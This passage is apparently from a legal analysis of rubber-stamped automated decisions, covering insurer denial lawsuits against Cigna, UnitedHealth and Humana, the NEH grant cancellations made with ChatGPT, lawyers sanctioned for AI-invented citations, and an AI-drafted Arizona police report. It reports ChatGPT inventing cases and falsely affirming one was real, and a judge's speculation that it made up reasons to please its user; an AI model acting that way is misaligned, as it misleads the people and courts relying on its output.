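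The FDA warned in its 2022 guidance that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer instead of several options, and when a doctor has to act urgently. It revised the guidance in January 2026 and became more willing to leave software unregulated if it gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. These rules apply to the software and do not set the standard of care for doctors. But if a developer avoided regulation because doctors could check the tool's reasoning, a patient's lawyer will want to know whether the patient's doctor checked it.

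Discrimination law can apply directly to the doctor or hospital. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in federally funded health care. The rule required providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. A doctor could meet the ordinary standard of care by using the same tool as other doctors, while her hospital broke the rule by making no effort to find out whether the tool used any of these factors.

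### The doctors' request for protection

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs' AI angst* that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose performance data. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they had required doctors to use a particular product. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that an AMA issue brief likewise gives doctors, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities.

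There is a good case for making a hospital pay if it forces its radiologists to use a poor tool. Whether the law protected individual doctors would depend on what the legislature meant by using a product "as intended". If the instructions require radiologists to read the scan themselves before accepting the result, the law would protect only those who did. If the instructions only require them to run the software on the right type of scan, the law would also protect a radiologist who approved every result without looking at the scan.

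## Insurance doctors who sign denials: the Cigna and UnitedHealth cases

A doctor who carelessly trusts software when treating a patient can commit malpractice. A health insurer's medical director decides whether the insurer will pay without ever meeting the patient, and patients have mostly challenged these decisions as broken promises rather than malpractice. In proposed class actions, they argue that Cigna, UnitedHealth and Humana told customers that medical staff would decide their claims, then left the decisions to software. In 2025, judges allowed part of each case to proceed, but no court has yet found that any of the three insurers broke its promise.

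### Denials signed in batches

In 2023 ProPublica reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". According to former employees, Cigna listed the illnesses for which it considered certain tests and procedures acceptable. If a claim paired one of these tests or procedures with any other diagnosis, the software marked it for denial. A medical director then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

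Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and the company paid.

The system made it worthwhile to refuse small claims. Former executives said that a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process in the usual way, so insurers often paid small claims instead. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If a doctor had read each file, the reviews would probably have cost more than they saved.

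Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, that it is incorrect to say doctors reject claims without examining them, and that nobody loses care, because the review happens after treatment. Its motion to dismiss the lawsuit called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". A list of approved pairs is much simpler than a predictive model, but a doctor can rubber-stamp the output of either.

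### What 1.2 seconds can prove

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each PxDx claim, the best-known figure in the case. It attributed the figure to internal company documents showing more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, but did not publish the calculation. The patients repeated the figure in their complaint, and the judge had to assume it was true at that stage, but nobody has yet tested it in court.

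An average can hide differences between cases. A doctor who read one file in every hundred for two minutes and signed the other 99 denials instantly would also average 1.2 seconds. But if the figure is right, the doctors spent a total of only 100 hours on 300,000 denials. At one minute per file, they could have read at most 6,000 files in that time, or 2% of the total.

Review time is better evidence of rubber-stamping than a low override rate, because careful review of accurate software can also produce a low override rate. A reviewer who averaged about one second per case cannot have read the medical records in most of them, however accurate the software was. Longer times prove less, because a doctor can leave a file open for five minutes without reading it.

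Cigna's best argument may be that doctors exercised their judgment earlier, when they decided which diagnoses justified each test. If a test is useless for a given condition, a doctor who read 10,000 files would reach the same answer each time. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, said it identified claims the company had a right to refuse. But the list cannot reflect a fact that appears only in the patient's notes, and a company that relies on the list alone has to account for what it told its customers.

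### The promise of a medical director

Cigna's policies stated that "a Medical Director" would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California considered whether signing a batch of denials could satisfy that wording (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

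The judge first had to decide which of the six named patients had standing to challenge PxDx, meaning the personal stake that a claimant needs. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a separate letter whenever it denies a claim through PxDx, and that three of the patients had no such letter. The patients alleged that Cigna often concealed its use of the system, but they offered no evidence. The judge found no genuine dispute that PxDx had not reviewed those three patients' claims, so they lacked standing to challenge it. One of them was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named.

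Unlike most of the ruling, this part rested on evidence. It also meant that the patients had to rely on Cigna's own letters to show that the system had affected them. Applicants who wanted to challenge a SCHUFA score faced a similar problem, because the lender held the file.

The patients brought three kinds of claim, two of them under ERISA, the federal law that governs employee benefit plans. The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because none of the patients had identified the specific plan terms that covered their treatment. But he let the patients whose insurance claims PxDx had reviewed continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act in plan members' interests.

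Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because, even by the patients' account, doctors used the system to deny claims. Courts sometimes defer to a plan administrator's reading of the plan. The judge assumed he owed Cigna this deference but still rejected its reading. In his view, the promise did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

The law firm Reed Smith argues that the judge "effectively ruled" on the merits and that the exchange of evidence is unlikely to change the outcome. That is probably right about what the promise means, which is a legal question, but it goes too far on the facts. Cigna told the court that PxDx allows its doctors to review claims and approve or deny them, and it can still try to prove that they did.

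The third claim, for unfair competition, relied on section 1367.01(e) of the California Health and Safety Code, which allows only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The judge held that the patients had adequately alleged a violation, since doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the software. ERISA overrides many state laws about benefit plans, but it exempts laws that regulate insurance. The judge decided that the California law qualified for this exemption, partly because it stops insurers from offering cheaper cover without professional review.

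Only two of the original six patients, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, were still named as claimants in August 2026. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that the patients seek class certification by 29 October and that written arguments finish in March 2027. They are sharing witnesses with *Snyder v. Cigna*, another PxDx class action in Connecticut.

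### A predicted date for leaving care

The software in the UnitedHealth case, nH Predict from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. A case manager enters details such as the patient's age, living situation and physical abilities, and the program compares them with a database reportedly covering six million patients. It then estimates the length of stay and a discharge date (Dinerstein, 2026, *The AIgorithm That Said No*).

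The claimants were patients and the estates of patients who had died. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers sell as an alternative to the government's Medicare programme for older people. The claimants allege that UnitedHealth ended payment for care according to the software's estimate, even when the treating doctor recommended more, and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from that estimate. Patients then had to leave care or pay for it themselves. Cigna denied claims after treatment, whereas UnitedHealth's denials could interrupt it.

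UnitedHealth says that medical directors make the decisions and calls the allegations "unfounded", according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). The company does not dispute that naviHealth uses nH Predict for patients in skilled nursing facilities. The parties disagree about whether the tool's estimate determines when coverage ends.

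Both statements could be partly true. Suppose a coordinator sends a patient's file to a medical director only when the stay is about to pass the predicted date. The medical director might read every file carefully and make every denial personally, but the software would still determine whose coverage came up for denial and when. The recruiter who read only the top 50 applications had the same limited influence.

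### Why the contract claims survived in Minnesota

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims on 13 February 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) first explains why the claimants could sue although none had completed the four levels of appeal normally required of Medicare patients. The judge waived the requirement because they alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that got near the end of the process. If that was true, almost nobody could finish it. The claimants also alleged that some patients had become sicker or died after losing coverage, harm that a later payment could not undo.

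The other obstacle was preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law. The standards in the Medicare Act override almost any state law that regulates the same aspect of a Medicare Advantage plan. The "bad faith" claims would have required the court to decide whether it was reasonable to deny coverage or to use nH Predict to do so. Federal rules already govern how insurers make these decisions, so the claims failed. Claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes failed for the same reason, as did a claim that UnitedHealth had unjustly enriched itself by withholding payments.

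The claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith survived because the court could decide them just by comparing UnitedHealth's conduct with its plan documents. Those documents stated that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about members' care. In a later order, Judge Tunheim confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the plan documents.

The odd result is that a state cannot require a Medicare Advantage insurer to review claims reasonably, but a customer can sue an insurer over a promise of human review that it chose to make. Without such a promise, all seven claims would have been dismissed. UnitedHealth's wording is looser than Cigna's, because "clinical services staff" could include employees who are not doctors. UnitedHealth might therefore keep its promise without having a doctor decide every case, as long as its clinical staff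 made the decisions.

### Humana and the price of a review

Humana also used nH Predict, according to customers who sued it in *Barrows v. Humana*. Humana allegedly refused one of them, Sharon Merkley, the same care seven times in 30 days, issuing a new denial whenever she won an appeal. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) largely followed *Lokken* but let claims for unjust enrichment and fraud proceed along with the two contract claims. It dismissed the other four claims.

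The difference comes from how the customers described their loss. In *Lokken* the unjust enrichment claim was about medical bills that UnitedHealth should have paid, so deciding it would have required the court to apply Medicare's coverage rules. Humana's customers said they had paid premiums for an individual assessment and received an automated one. On that theory they lost money when they bought the policy, so they do not have to prove that any denial was wrong. The proposed class includes people who never made a claim.

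Humana argued that its "Evidence of Coverage", the document that sets out a member's benefits, was not a contract, but the court pointed out that the document describes itself as "part of our contract with you". In the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a case plan filed with the court, Humana calls the allegations "categorically false". It says that physicians make every decision to deny post-acute care individually and that it did not use nH Predict for denials. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026), the customers had to ask for class certification by 25 June 2026 but told the court in May that they needed more time.

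If a court accepts the premium theory, even perfectly accurate software will not be a defence, because the insurer will still have sold a human review that it did not provide. Accuracy could reduce the damages, though, because customers might not have paid much extra for a doctor who would have reached the same answer.

UnitedHealth's customers also claim they overpaid. In August 2026 the company asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent customers from challenging a price a regulator has approved. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) objects that UnitedHealth has known about the overpayment theory since 2023 and raised the defence too late. If the court allows the defence and it succeeds, it could remove the most convenient way to measure the loss of a promised review.

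### The "90% error rate"

The complaints against UnitedHealth and Humana allege that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. This figure is often quoted as nH Predict's overall error rate, but it covers only the denials that patients appeal, and few do. JD Supra quotes the Humana complaint's estimate that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal when the company denies a claim.

Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 20 of them (0.2%), and 18 of those appeals (90%) succeed. If every appeal reached the right result, 18 of the denials were wrong and 2 were right. Nobody has checked the other 9,980, so the 90% reversal rate is consistent with an overall error rate anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if all were wrong.

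Patients who appeal are unlikely to be typical. A patient whose doctor writes a letter objecting to the denial is more likely to appeal and more likely to win, while someone too ill or confused to appeal may have an equally good case. A reversal also does not always mean that the first decision was careless, because the patient may have supplied new records. If UnitedHealth pays late-stage claims to avoid a ruling, as the patients allege, some reversals are not judgments about the claim.

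A figure that covers all denials, appealed or not, would be more useful. Dinerstein cites a report in which the US health department's Inspector General found that 13% of the prior authorisation requests denied by Medicare Advantage insurers had met Medicare's coverage rules. He explains that reversals on appeal are not an error rate, but then compares the 13% with an "error rate" of 80% for the algorithm, which is itself a reversal rate. The Inspector General's figure also covers insurers generally, so it does not measure nH Predict.

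A 90% reversal rate on appeal can be consistent with a 13% error rate across all denials. If 13% of the 10,000 denials were wrong, 1,300 patients were wrongly denied and 8,700 were rightly denied. To get 18 successful appeals and 2 failed ones, about 1.4% of the wrongly denied patients would have to appeal, compared with 0.02% of the others, making them about 60 times as likely to appeal. That is a very large difference, so a 90% reversal rate is still a reason to investigate, even though it doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong.

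Dinerstein also describes a peer-reviewed study of patient outcomes after insurers adopted nH Predict. Post-acute coverage fell by 13%, mostly because fewer patients stayed in nursing facilities for more than 30 days. The author found no increase in deaths or hospital readmissions and concluded that the tool had reduced relatively low-value care. This is good evidence against the claim that most of the lost care was essential, although some patients could have been harmed even if the averages did not change. The fall in coverage makes the study less helpful to an insurer that says the software did not influence coverage.

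### Rules that require an individual decision

California's section 1367.01(e), the provision at issue in the Cigna case, specifies who may refuse care. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, adds requirements about the basis for the decision. Reed Smith explains that SB 1120 and a similar Illinois law bar insurers from refusing care based solely on an algorithm. Insurers must consider the patient's own clinical circumstances, not just group data, and must disclose how they use the software. Bills in Washington, Nebraska and North Carolina had similar aims.

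An insurer that ended a patient's care on day 17 because similar patients usually went home on day 17 would break the rule about group data. It could comply by using the 17-day estimate to plan the discharge, then checking whether this patient could walk, wash and take medicine safely at home. But *Lokken* suggests that SB 1120 may not protect people with Medicare Advantage plans, because the state law regulates the same decisions as the federal rules.

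Under 42 CFR 422.101, a Medicare Advantage insurer must decide whether care is medically necessary based on the patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. In 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers that they may use software to predict a patient's length of stay but may not end post-acute care based on that prediction alone.

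The federal regulation's main weakness is enforcement. CMS can act against an insurer, but a patient who wants coverage has to appeal. The Kentucky court accepted, for the purposes of Humana's motion, that the insurer's alleged tactics would keep its conduct from ever being reviewed. A patient in that position may find a sentence in the plan document easier to enforce than the regulation.

### Evidence that could prove a breach

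UnitedHealth asked the court to limit discovery at first to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. The court refused on 8 September 2025, partly because splitting discovery would cause delay and duplicate work, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what it was for and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce its policies for post-acute claims since 2017, and documents on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth and the work of its internal AI Review Board. It does not have to disclose the model's source code, or the data and medical guidelines behind it.

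The court chose 2017 so that the patients could compare UnitedHealth's practices before and after it began using nH Predict in July 2019. It cited a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the change. The increase fits the patients' account, but stricter human review introduced at the same time could also have caused it.

UnitedHealth must produce records on how care coordinators and medical directors are evaluated, paid and disciplined, and these may be the most useful records. If managers marked employees down whenever a patient stayed longer than the algorithm estimated, employees would have had little real freedom to depart from the estimate, even with the formal power to do so. Zelle LLP's *AI Tools and Bad Faith Risk in Insurance Claim Handling* predicts that claimants will also ask insurers for override rates and staff guidance.

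Discharge dates could also help show whether reviewers assessed each patient. Patients with the same prediction recover at different speeds, so individual decisions should end coverage on a range of days. If coverage for 900 of 1,000 patients ended exactly on the predicted day, even though their doctors had recommended many different dates, it would be hard to believe that anyone had assessed them individually. For Cigna, the equivalent evidence would be computer logs showing how often a medical director opened a file or approved a claim that PxDx had marked for denial.

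The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 14 September 2026 to submit expert evidence for class certification. The form of the alleged breach could affect whether the court certifies the class. A rule requiring everyone to follow the estimate would raise the same question for every patient, but if only some medical directors read the files, a court might have to examine the denials one by one.

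## Officials and lawyers who sign what a chatbot wrote: the NEH grants ruling and court sanctions

In April 2025 letters went out cancelling more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds work in history, literature and related fields. Two officials from another body had chosen the grants, partly by asking ChatGPT about them, and they sent the letters with the name of the NEH's acting chairman typed at the bottom. He did not sign them, whereas Cigna's medical directors had signed the denials that software prepared. On 7 May 2026 Judge McMahon, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, ruled without a trial that the cancellations were unlawful.

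### From a spreadsheet to 1,400 letters

An NEH grant normally passes through a panel of experts, the agency's staff and a council of private citizens before the chairperson decides. Chairpersons have followed the council's advice more than 90% of the time. Cancellations were rare. An official with about two decades at the agency could recall only a couple, and his examples involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

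In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection to DEI and related subjects. On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body Trump had created to cut spending. Neither had worked in government or assessed a humanities project before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

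Fox then used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants the staff had rated "N/A". He pasted in each project's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and then explaining briefly. He did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

Almost anything can "relate at all" to diversity or inclusion. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted to give visitors an "inclusive" experience, and for recordings of Boston Pops concerts, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. For a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments, it gave a summary followed by "#DEI". It also answered yes for discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would read war literature.

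Nobody corrected these answers. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox looked at each grant's description, size and unspent balance. They did not open the applications or the experts' reviews. Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the lists he sent to Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, who did not know that ChatGPT had written them.

McDonald did object. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare any project whose stated rationale showed that it had no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. The day before, Fox had told him they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had not pressured them and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

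The final lists contained about 1,477 grants to cancel, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived. The officials had marked 1,057 grants as DEI. The judge found that the other 400 or so, which had no such label, were cancelled because the previous administration had awarded them, so a "no" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant.

Fox sent most of the letters on 2 April. They said that the grantees' projects no longer fitted the agency's priorities and did not comply with the grant terms, although DOGE had not checked anyone's compliance. The letters did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. The government at first gave the court only 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. The judge ordered a fuller search, and the government produced about 3,700 more.

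Those documents changed the case. In 2025, before the judge had seen them, she thought the grantees were unlikely to prove that DOGE had acted without legal authority. In 2026, the grantees won on that point.

### The three grounds of the ruling

Congress gave power over NEH grants to the chairperson, not to DOGE. The government argued that DOGE only advised and McDonald decided, and McDonald testified that he was "the final decider". But he could not explain why some grants survived and others did not, and his own email contradicted him. The judge called his name on the letters a "fig leaf".

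This ground comes closest to the problem of rubber-stamping, although McDonald did look at the explanations and say that some made no sense. He lacked the power to change the result, whereas earlier chairs, who had agreed with their council in nine cases out of ten, could have refused.

The judge held that DOGE had violated the grantees' right to free speech. NEH grants support the grantees' own expression, not the government's message, so the government may set lawful priorities for future grants but may not withdraw a grant because it dislikes the viewpoint of the work. The judge found that DOGE had done this, and that it had also penalised grantees for their perceived association with the Biden administration. Cancelling a grant because DOGE thought the project concerned DEI was unlawful whether or not it did.

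*Equal protection.* DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants. One grant would have funded a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction. ChatGPT had labelled it DEI because the massacre affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed with the label when lawyers questioned him, and explained, "It's focused on a singular race." The government must show that a racial classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and the judge found that it had not come close to showing this.

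None of these grounds depends on ChatGPT's mistakes or on how little Fox checked. Better review would have corrected the whaling museum's label, but the cancellations would still have been unlawful. Even if Fox had read every application and identified the DEI projects perfectly, he would have had no authority to cancel them, and he would still have chosen them for their viewpoint.

The grantees also challenged the quality of the decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside an agency's action as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem. Judge McMahon did not decide that claim because the grantees had already won and recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether her court could hear such claims about grants. The ruling therefore does not establish how carefully an official must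 check a chatbot's answer.

### Why the government could not blame ChatGPT

The government suggested that ChatGPT had caused any viewpoint discrimination. Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step". The judge replied that DOGE had selected the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could identify a single grant that Fox had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT's explanation.

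She stated a general rule that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications as part of its official actions, they are the government's own "for constitutional purposes". The rule mattered to the outcome, because she had to reject the government's excuse to rule against it. But she would probably have reached the same result if Fox had used only his list of keywords.

She speculated that ChatGPT might have inferred what Fox wanted and invented reasons to satisfy him. That is possible, but the ruling doesn't depend on it, and the wording of Fox's question is enough to explain many of the odd answers.

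The attribution rule was easy to apply here because Fox himself supplied the forbidden criterion. A harder case would involve an official who asks a chatbot to find the weakest 100 projects and accepts a list in which projects on Black history are heavily over-represented. Under the judge's reasoning, the official would be responsible for the list. But when a criterion is neutral on its face, unequal results do not normally violate equal protection unless the claimant also proves a discriminatory purpose, and accepting the list would not prove one.

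The judge ordered the government to withdraw the letters and treat them as having no legal effect. She did not order it to pay the grants immediately, and NEH can still end a grant on lawful, individual grounds. A separate appeal by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the organisations that sued, concerns the closure of NEH offices and programmes rather than the cancelled grants, and is set for a hearing on 29 May 2026, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

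### Judicial review of an official who defers

Kazim and Tomlinson identify several doctrines in English judicial review that a court could apply when someone challenges an official for following a computer too readily. These could apply, for example, if a British funding body had asked a chatbot Fox's question and cancelled the grant for the history of plastics because the answer was yes.

The grantee could argue that the official ignored relevant considerations, such as the application and the experts' reviews. Kazim and Tomlinson caution that this doctrine is limited, because courts generally let officials choose which facts to consider unless the law requires them to consider a particular fact or the fact is obviously important. A statute like the NEH's, which tells the agency to support work on minority cultures, would help a grantee whose project concerned such a culture.

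An official can also go wrong by considering something irrelevant. If the chatbot was asked only whether a project relates to DEI, its answer is not evidence that the project wastes money. A court can sometimes intervene because the official got a fact wrong. That argument would work better against a false statement about who received the grant than against the label "DEI", since people can reasonably disagree about what the label covers.

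The rule against fettering discretion applies if the official treats every yes from the chatbot as final. Kazim and Tomlinson cite *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), which involved no computer. The housing minister had refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide. He could have given the objection great weight if he had kept an open mind. An official can likewise rely heavily on a good model, as long as unusual facts could still change the result.

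Finally, the grantee could argue that the official did not find out enough before deciding. Spending half an hour on each of the 1,400 applications would take 700 hours, or almost nine weeks for two people working full time. An English court might accept a quicker method, such as reading only the applications that the software had flagged, but it would be less likely to accept that nobody needed to open any of them.

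The court in the Austrian jobseeker case accepted that the employment advisers made the actual decisions, partly because the software could not overwrite their corrections. McDonald was in the opposite position because Fox and Cavanaugh could and did overrule him.

A claimant would also have to discover that a chatbot was involved. The NEH grantees learned this only because the court ordered the government to hand over its files. English courts rarely make such orders in judicial review, so a grantee there who received an equally uninformative letter might never find out.

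### Lawyers must read what they cite

Judge McMahon observed that every lawyer caught filing citations invented by AI could have said "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT". Most have instead accepted their punishment. The excuse would fail in US federal courts because, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments have a proper basis. The signer has this duty regardless of who or what wrote the text.

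The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Roberto Mata sued the airline, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research and included several non-existent cases from it in a court filing. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing, without checking the cases. Before the airline's lawyers said they could not find the cases, Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one was real, and it had answered that it was. The two lawyers later gave the court what they presented as the text of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

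Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but said lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. LoDuca had trusted Schwartz, and Schwartz had trusted ChatGPT to check itself, so neither had compared the citations with an independent source such as a legal database, which would have exposed the problem within minutes.

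A lawyer who fails to check a citation has breached a duty, but may escape a fine by admitting the failure at once. Because Castel had raised the issue of sanctions himself, he had to find that the lawyers acted in bad faith before he could sanction them. He found bad faith because they had consciously avoided the truth and misled the court after others questioned the cases.

In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers New York said that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, to confirm that they exist and are still valid. The court referred a lawyer to its disciplinary panel for citing a non-existent case.

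The High Court in London took a similar position in *Ayinde* (2025), which combined two cases. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. She denied using AI to write the document, but the court did not accept her explanation. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client, who had used AI. Of the 45 authorities cited in that case, 18 did not exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and it referred both lawyers to their regulators. It warned that serious cases could lead to contempt proceedings or referral to the police. It also called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps, because guidance alone had not worked.

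Courts can be this strict because lawyers can easily check whether a cited case exists and get a clear answer. A loan officer, by contrast, can read an entire file and still be unsure whether the applicant will repay. A judge can also find a fake citation without a claimant's help. Nobody has to prove how long the lawyer spent on the filing or obtain records of what the lawyer opened, as the patients suing Cigna must do.

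It is harder to catch a lawyer who cites a real case for something it did not decide. Porcha Woodruff's lawyers did this with *Weser v. Goodson*. To find the mistake, they would have had to read the passage in context, not just confirm that the case exists.

### What a growing count says about deterrence

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented. By the end of 2025 it contained more than 500 decisions from many countries, although a large share involved people representing themselves, who have no professional licence to lose.

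A rising total does not prove that sanctions have failed, because the total depends on how many people use AI for court documents, how often they file invented material and how often somebody notices. Suppose that in one year lawyers use AI for 50,000 filings, one in 500 of those contains an invented case, and courts catch half of these, or 50 filings. Two years later lawyers use AI for 400,000 filings, only one in 1,000 contains an invented case, and courts catch three-quarters. Courts would then record 300 filings, six times as many as before, even though the error rate had halved.

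The count could also fall because opponents stopped checking citations, even if lawyers became more careless. A better test would be to check every citation in a random sample of filings each year and compare the error rates of lawyers and people representing themselves, who face weaker penalties. If the lawyers' rate fell much faster, that would suggest that sanctions were working, because better models would lower the rate for both groups.

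Small fines may not deter much by themselves. Suppose checking 20 citations takes a lawyer 100 minutes, worth $500 in working time. If an unchecked filing has a 1% chance of leading to a $5,000 fine, the expected fine is $50. The threat of losing clients or a licence has to provide the rest of the incentive. Courts could also make checking easier by requiring a link to every case cited, so that a clerk or a simple program could flag cases that can't be found before a judge reads the filing.

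### The Arizona police report

A judge cannot look up what a police officer saw at the roadside the way they can look up a citation. On 29 October 2026 an Arizona state trooper arrested a man on suspicion of drink-driving. According to the police report, the man had driven at about 100 miles per hour, smelled of alcohol and shown "six out of six" signs of intoxication in roadside tests. The report ended with a notice that Truleo AI had helped generate it. Henderson quotes a further sentence stating that all the facts came from the officer's account.

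At the man's first hearing, Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner acting as the judge, said he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the factual allegations. He therefore could not determine probable cause and released the man. ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) notes that the order did not end the case. Henderson adds that the man failed to appear for a court date on 12 November.

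A lawyer for the police department told ABC News that under its rules the trooper remains the author and must compare the draft with body-camera footage and other evidence, then correct any errors. A supervisor must also review the report. A report checked this way could be more accurate than one written from memory at the end of a shift. But the notice identified only the source of the facts, not whether anyone had checked them. Uber's written protocols likewise did not show whether anyone had followed them.

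Under Judge McMahon's rule, the trooper takes responsibility for every sentence in the draft by adopting it, as DOGE did for ChatGPT's labels. That would not have solved Fenzel's problem, because signing a sentence that the software supplied does not make it something the trooper observed. A count of six signs of intoxication is good evidence for an arrest if he made the count and dictated it, but it is not evidence at all if the software filled it in because such reports usually contain it.

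Fenzel's approach may teach officers to disclose less, because a trooper who had used the same software but left out the notice would probably have got a finding of probable cause. The Kentucky detective in *Osorio* is now in court partly because he allegedly told a magistrate too little about a face match. Courts could reduce the temptation to withhold information by requiring disclosure and telling officers what else to provide. In the Arizona case, a short sworn statement that the trooper had watched the footage and counted the six signs himself might have been enough.

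## How regulators define meaningful human review

The Arizona trooper's department required him to compare an AI-drafted report with the footage, but the judge could not tell whether he had done so. Legislators and regulators face a similar problem when they write general rules for reviewers, because they have to define real review in advance, in terms that an organisation cannot satisfy with paperwork alone.

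In EU and UK data protection law, and in California, the special rules on automated decisions do not apply if a person took a real part in the decision. The EU's AI Act instead requires anyone who supplies or uses a high-risk system to provide for human oversight.

### The European guidelines on Article 22

The GDPR does not define "solely" automated. The EU's data protection authorities interpreted the term in joint guidelines finalised in February 2018, before the regulation began to apply on 25 May. Under the guidelines, the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, must make sure that oversight is meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In its data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks, the controller should also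 record how far people take part in the decision and at what stage.

Under the guidelines, someone who routinely applies automated profiles without actually influencing the result does not count as a reviewer. Campaigners welcomed the draft's statement that controllers cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", but Privacy International's *Submission on profiling guidance* (2017) asked the authorities to go further. It pointed to an example with two cases, one where a person decides on a loan using an automated profile and one where an algorithm decides without meaningful human input. The example leaves out the loan officer who reads the profile and always follows it. The SCHUFA judgment later covered much of that gap by treating the score itself as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

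The guidelines do not bind courts, although the authorities that wrote them also impose the fines. The EU may still amend the underlying law, the GDPR. In July, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that legislators were still considering a proposal to do so and had postponed a vote because they disagreed about its content.

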